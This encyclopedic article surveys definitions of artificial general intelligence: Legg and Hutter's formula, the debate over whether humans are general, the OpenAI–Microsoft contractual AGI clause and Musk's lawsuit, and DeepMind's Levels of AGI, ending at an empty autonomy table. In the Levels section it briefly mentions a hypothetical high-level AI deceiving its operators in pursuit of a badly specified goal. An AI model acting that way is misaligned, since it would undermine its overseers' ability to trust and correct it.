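# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and transformative AI

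## What a definition of general AI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans over a wide range of tasks. "General" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as a chess program, which may beat every living player but can do nothing else. Beyond that, researchers disagree about which tasks count, which humans set the standard and how wide the range has to be. Companies that name AGI as their goal have added their own definitions.

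Whether a claim about AGI is true can depend on how the term is defined. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fridman had proposed an unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The two statements are compatible under Fridman's test, but most researchers use the term to mean a much wider range of mental skills than building one successful company would require.

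### Five choices

A definition of general AI has to settle which tasks count. The broadest answer is everything that people do. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had something like this in mind in 1970, when he predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* opens with his prediction. A narrower answer includes only mental work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory now called Google DeepMind, requires an AGI to do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Others count only paid work, as in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

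A related choice is whether the machine needs a body. Plumbing is economically valuable, so a definition based on paid work includes it unless the definition specifically excludes it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said on the radio programme Science Friday that companies usually exclude physical jobs such as plumbing and roofing by adding the word "cognitive". At the other extreme, the coffee test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

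Then there is the human to compare the machine with. Legg's phrase leaves open which people he means. DeepMind researchers, Legg among them, proposed in March 2026 to use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had chosen a "well-educated adult" the year before. The nonprofit research group METR, in *AGI*, reserves the term for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that take months. These standards lie far apart. The median adult cannot read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement, so a machine could equal that adult in everything and still be no use to a hospital or a law firm. With the bar at the best expert in every field, no person who ever lived would clear it. (Artificial superintelligence, AI smarter than all humans combined, is a further milestone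 again, although public discussion often runs the two together.)

A definition has to settle how much of the range of tasks a system must cover. If it must cover every task, a single gap disqualifies it. Requiring only most tasks leaves room for gaps, and using an average lets strengths offset weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, say forming long-term memories. Its average is 90, but it would fail the rule that the DeepMind researchers suggested in 2026, which requires an AI to reach at least the human median on each of ten mental faculties. Those researchers describe today's models as similarly uneven, or "jagged", meaning ahead of most people in areas such as mathematics and factual recall and far behind even average people in others, such as learning from experience.

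The last choice is what counts as evidence that a system is general AI. Most definitions use performance. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of an earlier DeepMind proposal from 2023, told Scientific American that she and her colleagues left aside the scientific question of how a system gets its results. Mitchell worries that a machine that scores well on the bar exam may not be able to do what a human with the same score could, since it may be repeating material from its training. François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it already knows. Other definitions are based on a system's effects on the world instead of its abilities. METR lists two of these, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP, along with the related idea of transformative AI, which means AI that changes society about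 as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI might change society that much while lacking many human abilities, or have all of them and change little because nobody uses it.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. The paper mainly concerns molecular manufacturing, in which tiny self-copying machines would build products, including weapons, at enormous speed. Gubrud feared that this would set off an arms race that nobody could stabilise. He thought advanced AI could have the same effect by itself, because it would replace people, who get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars".

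Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include managing a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. What mattered to him was that such systems could replace human brains in this work, and he did not require them to work like a brain or be conscious.

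His paper fell into obscurity, and the term was later reinvented. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". He knew the title would annoy people because, as he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not thrilled with it, but the obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" also had a useful echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well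 on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel heard about Gubrud only some years later.

The name was also partly political. In Mitchell's account, it appealed to researchers who thought the field had lost sight of its original aim and was working on single tasks instead. Their leading example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a "pejorative" because it implied that only some of her colleagues were doing the important work. She points out that some of the narrow projects later helped advance the whole field.

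Goertzel's book defined AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems that they did not know about when they were made. Kahn objects that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count. The definition also doesn't compare these systems with people. That comparison, which now seems to be the core of the idea, was in Gubrud's definition and returned in Legg's later one.

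### The drift away from physical tasks

By a common account, the definition of AGI has narrowed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, then any task a human could do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable computer tasks, such as coding and writing accurate prose. Mitchell gives nearly the same sequence, from physical tasks to cognitive ones to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

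Both accounts give the same explanation, that robotics lagged behind software. The lag reflects Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and often the reverse. Computers easily handle complicated mathematics, but most robots still struggle to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors' survival depended on moving about, so evolution honed that skill until it felt effortless, whereas we notice the effort of chess because survival never depended on it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to compute.

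The account needs some historical correction. Science News dates the term to the mid-20th century, which fits neither Gubrud's paper nor Goertzel's recollection, and the 1997 definition already required a machine to replace the brain but not the hands. Minsky did expect his machine to grease a car, but he was predicting human-level machines decades before the first known use of "AGI". So physical tasks were probably part of the older goal of human-level machines and only partly carried over to AGI. The evidence for the later narrowing, from mental work in general to work at a computer, looks stronger, and METR's "non-physical work" is a recent example. If researchers drop the tasks that machines do badly from the definition, it becomes easier to meet even if no machine improves.

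### A definition with no human and no body in it

A definition can leave out both. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts and summarized what they had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

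$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π (pi), is the system being tested, defined formally as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and yields the next action. An environment, μ (mu), takes the action and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually detect this and change its guess.

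V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in one environment over the whole future. E is the set of environments in the sum, which includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. (The coin game would need its later rewards scaled down to qualify.) The limit on total reward keeps the totals finite and means Legg and Hutter don't have to choose how much a later reward is worth relative to an earlier one.

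The weights depend on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. Each environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so every extra bit halves it. An environment with a shortest description of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of roughly a millionth. Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted results over all environments, and the sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

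Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will on average do well under the formula.

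The measure ranks a crude learning program above Deep Blue. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. A program that just keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher, because almost every environment contains some regularity that it can use. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

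The formula doesn't refer to people, or to physical parts such as eyes, hands or wheels. Observations and actions are only symbols passed back and forth, so a robot and a chatbot can both take the test. Legg and Hutter call the measure "in no way anthropocentric", and they do not assume that a human would do especially well on it. Much of the human brain processes input from the senses, which makes it "quite specialised", and they say a person might not score that high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

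K is not computable, so nobody can work out the value of Υ for any real system. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test from it and acknowledged that doing so is not straightforward. K also depends somewhat on the reference computer, and choosing a different one can change which of two agents scores higher. The weighting is disputed too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even better approximations would not establish whether AGI has arrived, because the formula can rank two agents but sets no value of Υ at which an agent becomes generally intelligent.

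### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think it is a mistake to use human ability, the obvious standard, to define general AI. They argue that people are not general, and that it is circular to call ourselves general based on the tasks that matter to us and then use ourselves as the model of generality. Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. He is much better than other humans, but they are bad at chess, and he is not good at it compared with a modern program. Writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. People also cannot echolocate at a high level, as some animals do to find their way. They argue that we miss such gaps because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

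Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have both answered that this confuses general intelligence with the universal kind in Legg and Hutter's formula. They say the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but reply that even if it is true, real people have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, since Hassabis and Musk concede most of what is in dispute by assuming enough time and memory.

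The paper argues that existing definitions are either inconsistent or infeasible. In its view, definitions that take humans as the measure are inconsistent because they call human intelligence "general" when it is not. Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible because a system with finite energy cannot become strong in an unlimited number of environments. The paper proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans cannot.

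One can accept nearly all of this and keep the human standard. Goertzel accepts that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, although he writes that some systems are more general than others. Legg, who helped devise a formula for intelligence that makes no reference to people, now calls what people can typically do "the natural minimum bar". Human ability can serve as a minimum without being the ideal, just as engineers rate motors in horsepower without supposing that the horse is the ideal engine. Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal needs the same bar, because showing that a system can "exceed humans" requires measuring what humans can do. Their objection has more force against the tempting conclusion that a machine which matches us could do anything. It also counts against making human ability the final goal for engineers, because many useful tasks lie outside it.

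People who agree on a standard for AGI can still disagree about which systems meet it. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that by reasonable standards current language models already are AGI. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they look for depth and for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. The DeepMind paper, published a month later, requires a system to reach the human median in each of ten faculties. The models of that spring had the breadth that Chen and colleagues were looking for, but they still fell short of the median in several of the ten.

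## OpenAI's definition by economic work, and the Microsoft contract that depended on it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory. In it, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition was probably precise enough for a statement of purpose. But a year later OpenAI began a partnership with Microsoft in which some of Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, so a lot of money came to depend on what the term meant.

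### What each phrase leaves open

"Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a program that waits for instructions at every step. OpenAI did not specify how long a system must be able to work alone, or how much human checking is compatible with autonomy. If a program drafts a contract in ten minutes and a lawyer then spends an hour correcting it, it is unclear which of them did the work. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous. It may just refer to a kind of thing, but read literally it would include a collection of specialised programs that together cover most work, even if none of them is general.

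"Outperform humans" could refer to the typical worker in each occupation or to the best one. The comparison could also be of quality or of cost. An employer might prefer a translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional but costs a thousandth as much. The comparison also depends on whether the humans have AI tools. An AI assistant may do better than an accountant working without AI but worse than an accountant who uses it.

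"Most economically valuable work" is even harder to interpret. People usually read it as a majority of the work that has economic value, but it could also mean the work with the highest value, such as surgery or running a large company. Even on the usual reading, it is unclear what to count, since a majority of jobs is different from a majority of tasks, hours or wages. And if value means what somebody pays, a parent's unpaid childcare does not count, even though a nanny's work does.

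A task also pays less once a machine does it cheaply, and people move to work that machines still do badly. If the test covers whatever work people are paid for at the time, it gets harder to pass as AI improves. A test based on the paid work of a fixed year, such as 2018, would avoid this, but OpenAI did not specify a year.

OpenAI had also made a promise in its charter that depended on the definition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to forecast when someone else's systems would meet the definition, which is harder than judging whether existing systems already do.

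OpenAI (2019) described AGI differently when it announced the Microsoft partnership in July 2019. It called AGI a system that can master a field of study "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. OpenAI had published two descriptions of AGI within fifteen months, and a machine could satisfy either one without satisfying the other. For example, it could do most office work without being anywhere near Curie's level in physics.

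### Whether physical work counts

The charter does not mention physical work. Commentators often read AGI as excluding it. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, for example, takes the term to mean systems that match or surpass humans at "intellectual tasks". OpenAI's 2019 description, which refers to fields of study, fits that reading. But the charter does not use the word "cognitive", the usual term for excluding jobs such as plumbing.

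An estimate from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic gives an idea of how much depends on this. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classified every US occupation by whether people could do it from home, then weighted the results by employment. It estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs tend to pay more than the rest and account for 46% of all wages.

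Suppose an AI could do all the work in those jobs better than people, and nothing else. If all wages count, it covers $46 of every $100, just short of "most". To pass half, it would also have to do the work behind about 7% of the remaining wages. If only non-physical work counts, and home-based work is used as a proxy for it, the same AI covers all of it and would have passed the threshold at $23, half of that $46. A system that could do the work behind a quarter of all US wages would be AGI on this narrower reading, but only about halfway to AGI on the broader one.

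Work that can be done from home is only a rough proxy for mental work. A hospital doctor reasons a great deal but can't do her job from home, so the true share of wages earned by mental work could be higher than 46%, perhaps more than half. But Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard their 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that could plausibly be done entirely from home. They also found lower shares in poorer countries, so an AI limited to such jobs would probably fall further short in a worldwide count.

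Wages also don't show how much an economy could produce with only one part of its workforce. Dingel and Neiman, summarizing their work for the economists' network CEPR, warned that jobs people can do at home and jobs they cannot are likely to depend on each other. For example, an architect's drawings are of little use if nobody pours the concrete. Because the estimate is so close to half, any of these adjustments could change whether the imagined AI meets the definition on the broad reading.

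### From "pre-AGI technologies" to $100 billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said at the time that its AGI research needed a lot of money for computing power. To raise it, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market, because building a product itself would have changed the company's focus. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that this did not conflict with its anti-corporate founding philosophy, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

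In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3, its language model at the time, exclusively to Microsoft. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later sued it, alleges in his *Complaint* (2024) that the terms gave Microsoft no rights to AGI and let OpenAI's nonprofit board decide when AGI had arrived. That is one party's version, but the companies later decided to have outsiders verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which suggests that its declaration alone had previously been enough.

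In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's public statements and points out that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the charter's. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI by profit in a 2023 agreement, which neither company had published. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, which were about $100 billion according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

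There is some logic to the $100 billion figure, because OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn. Willison quotes a story that the financial columnist Matt Levine made up in 2023, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, hands the investors a cheque for their capped return and continues without them. Under the $100 billion test, OpenAI would reach AGI at about the point where it could afford that cheque. This is a sensible rule for dividing money between two companies, because Microsoft could not lose its rights before OpenAI could pay what it owed.

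The profit test is a poor measure of general intelligence. Companies have made profits on that scale from oil and from phones. A laboratory could also build a system that does everything a person can and earn very little from it, if competitors build similar ones and prices collapse. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the agreement added the profit test to a version of the charter's definition. Requiring both would stop a narrow but lucrative product from qualifying, but a general system that made no money would still fail the test.

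The Decoder's summary also differs from the passage that Willison quotes in saying that the systems "need to generate" the returns, whereas the passage requires only the ability to do so. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so if it actually had to earn $100 billion, AGI could hardly arrive before the 2030s, however good the models were. The Information's source also said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, so a clause that required actual earnings would have taken very little from Microsoft. The ability to earn $100 billion could come much sooner, but someone would have to judge it from a forecast, and the two companies would have opposing interests in whether to accept that forecast.

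### Who gained from declaring AGI

As long as declaring AGI would end Microsoft's rights, OpenAI had a reason to do it early, because it could then sell its best technology elsewhere and keep more of the revenue. Microsoft therefore had reason to want a later declaration. In 2025, while the companies were negotiating OpenAI's change into a more conventional business, Windows Central reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for bad faith, but the case might have dragged on.

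OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It wanted Microsoft's support for its new corporate structure, and declaring AGI when few researchers would have believed it might have damaged its credibility and led to a lawsuit.

Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Microsoft also agreed to OpenAI's restructuring and held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, in the new company. Six months later the two companies changed the terms again.

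| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No mention in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
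| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models for other companies' software | Only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

Under the October terms, Microsoft had much less to lose if AGI was declared. A verdict in 2027 that AGI had been reached would have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights, and would have ended its access to new research methods about three years early. Microsoft would have kept its licence for the models, including their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). It also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would have to keep its models below agreed limits on computing power. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained a large equity stake.

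That stake reduced the conflict between the companies but did not remove it. If a verdict of AGI had saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments, Microsoft would have lost that $1 billion as a business partner and gained a claim to about $270 million of it as a shareholder, so it would still have preferred a later date. The panel's announced task was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, so it could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too soon. But OpenAI could still delay a verdict by saying nothing, because the published terms gave the panel no way to act without a declaration.

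According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not name the panel's members or criteria, so the public could not tell what test it would use. The article also reports that the companies' chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, had no shared definition or timeline when they appeared together on a podcast. It points out that both had already played down the term on which their contract depended. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella had made a similarly dismissive remark. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would rather aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 than look for a definition of AGI to satisfy everyone, though they would also define that researcher when the time came.

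On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that none of this changed their relationship, and that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The companies did not publish the definition in the statement, and it is unclear whether it was still the $100 billion test.

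Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the payment terms. Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI will pay Microsoft its revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel. Willison took the quoted words to mean that the AGI clause was dead, "as far as I can tell", and Field reached the same conclusion in The Verge (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*). They are probably right about all the commercially important terms, since the licence and the payments now end on fixed dates and OpenAI can sell on any cloud. However, the full contract is not public, and it is unclear from the announcement what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods.

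Reuters had considered a contractual dispute almost inevitable because the agreement was vague and large sums were at stake. Now that the dates are fixed and the payments are capped, neither company has much left to gain from disputing whether a model is AGI.

### The 2026 principles

The day before the amendment, OpenAI published a new statement of what guides its work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. "AGI" appears twice, compared with twelve times in the much shorter charter, and Altman does not define it. It appears once in the mission, which is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and once in a remark that OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

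Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reads this as a shift of attention away from AGI and towards getting AI to as many people as possible. She also notes that the new principles omit the 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI and help it instead. This omission seems more important than a change in how often a word occurs, which may be only a matter of style, because the promise committed OpenAI to a sacrifice and the definition of AGI helped determine when it would apply. In the new text Altman describes AI as arriving in successive levels of capability, each of which society has to absorb. On that view, the exact moment when a system becomes AGI matters less.

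It isn't clear that OpenAI has formally given up the old commitments. In August 2026 the charter was still on its website, including the definition and the promise. OpenAI (2026) also repeated the mission, including its reference to AGI, in a public policy agenda that June, and by September the company was talking publicly about an AGI era. Readers still have to go back to the 2018 definition to find out what OpenAI means by AGI in its mission.

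### The claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

Musk tried to have a court apply the clause. He sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024, arguing that it had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for humanity's benefit rather than private profit. His lawyers alleged in the complaint that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before, "is an AGI algorithm". If so, GPT-4 would fall outside Microsoft's licence, and Microsoft would have no right to build it into its Office software.

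As evidence, they cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier test. They also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early version of AGI, but the researchers had added "yet still incomplete", which weakens the quotation considerably. The exam results fit the complaint's loose description of AGI, a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". They are much weaker evidence that GPT-4 meets the charter's test, because passing the bar exam is not the same as doing a lawyer's job, and a handful of exams covers far less than most economically valuable work.

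Musk's lawyers also argued that OpenAI's board could no longer fairly judge whether the company had reached AGI. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of its members left. The complaint alleges that Altman chose the new members with Microsoft's blessing and that they were "ill equipped by design" to make the decision independently. Musk therefore worried that the board would never declare AGI, for Microsoft's sake, while a year later Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too soon. Both worries are plausible, since whoever controlled the decision had a financial interest in it.

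OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported. Musk withdrew it the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. In August 2024 he filed a new lawsuit in federal court with broader demands. He asked the judge to declare that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI and outside Microsoft's licence, according to the passage reprinted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. To grant this, the judge would have had to choose a definition of AGI and apply it to particular products.

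The request for a ruling on AGI no longer appears among the 21 counts on the cover of Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), from May of that year. Those counts concern matters such as fraud, competition law and breach of charitable trust. By then the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had split the case and sent some of the claims to an early trial. Her order on those claims, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), deals with what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk and whether they had deceived him. She could decide these questions without considering what any model could do.

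The trial ended on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, and they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). That finding also meant they did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge dismissed the suit the same day, and the court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

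## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems, whereas OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a yes-or-no answer to whether AGI had arrived. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), often called "Levels of AGI", rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. It compares this scale to the standard levels of driving automation, which let people discuss the stages between an ordinary car and a fully self-driving one. A 2025 version renames level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but keeps the same principles and percentiles, and still rates no system above the lowest level of AGI.

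### Six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine existing concepts of AGI or something close to it, including the Turing test, the definition in OpenAI's charter and Legg's definition. They drew six principles from the strengths and weaknesses of these concepts.

"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, regardless of its internal processes. Scientists have no agreed way to determine whether a machine is conscious, so requiring consciousness would make the definition impractical. An AGI also doesn't have to learn as people do, since language models already perform well without doing so.

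Morris and colleagues require good performance as well as breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the leading language models of mid-2023 were already AGI, because they could discuss many topics in many languages and learn new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that attempting mathematics or programming is not enough if the model is not reliably correct.

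Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. They point out that most definitions concern non-physical tasks and that robots lag behind software. The lag is a weak reason to exclude physical tasks, because a task that machines do badly may still take intelligence. Their better argument is that even if a system needs a body to learn enough about the world, as some researchers believe, the body would be a means of reaching AGI and not part of the definition. They think OpenAI's charter probably leaves out robots too, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is only indirect evidence, since a company can close a division for many reasons.

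Google DeepMind's definition of AGI requires metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. An AGI must be able to learn new skills, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. It must also know when to ask for help, which takes some awareness of its own limits. A system that had memorised the answers to every existing exam but could not learn anything new would not qualify.

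Another principle is to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A program that can do an accountant's job counts even if the law forbids firms to use it. Otherwise the arrival of AGI would depend on legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to the technology. The $100 billion test in the Microsoft contract would break this principle if it required OpenAI to earn the money, but not if it only required systems capable of earning it.

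The tests should also resemble real tasks that people value, including social and artistic ones, even if that rules out some tests that are easy to score automatically. Finally, a definition should describe stages on the way to AGI, so that researchers and regulators can set tests and identify risks for each stage.

### Levels and percentiles

The grid has two columns for generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

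| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
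| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison for English writing includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels much harder to reach. Suppose 2% of adults can program. A system that equals the median programmer programs better than about 99% of all adults but only just reaches the Competent level. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd thinks skilled people are the more useful comparison because employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than people chosen at random.

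Morris and colleagues do not always apply this standard strictly. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general. They call their ratings of the examples approximate, and suggest that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice because most users can't write the prompts that get the best results from it.

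Several rival definitions fit on the scale. The models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called AGI are at level 1, Legg's definition corresponds best to level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter to level 4. The risks also differ by level. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes than a Competent one but could replace workers in more and more industries. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks mainly at levels 4 and 5, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

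In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. It therefore classed them overall as "Emerging AGI". That rating is now largely out of date. By early 2026, Todd considered the best models expert at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers, but thought nearly anyone could still run a project lasting several days better than the models could.

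### Autonomy

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for how people and AI divide work. The last column below lists the abilities they think would probably make each arrangement workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
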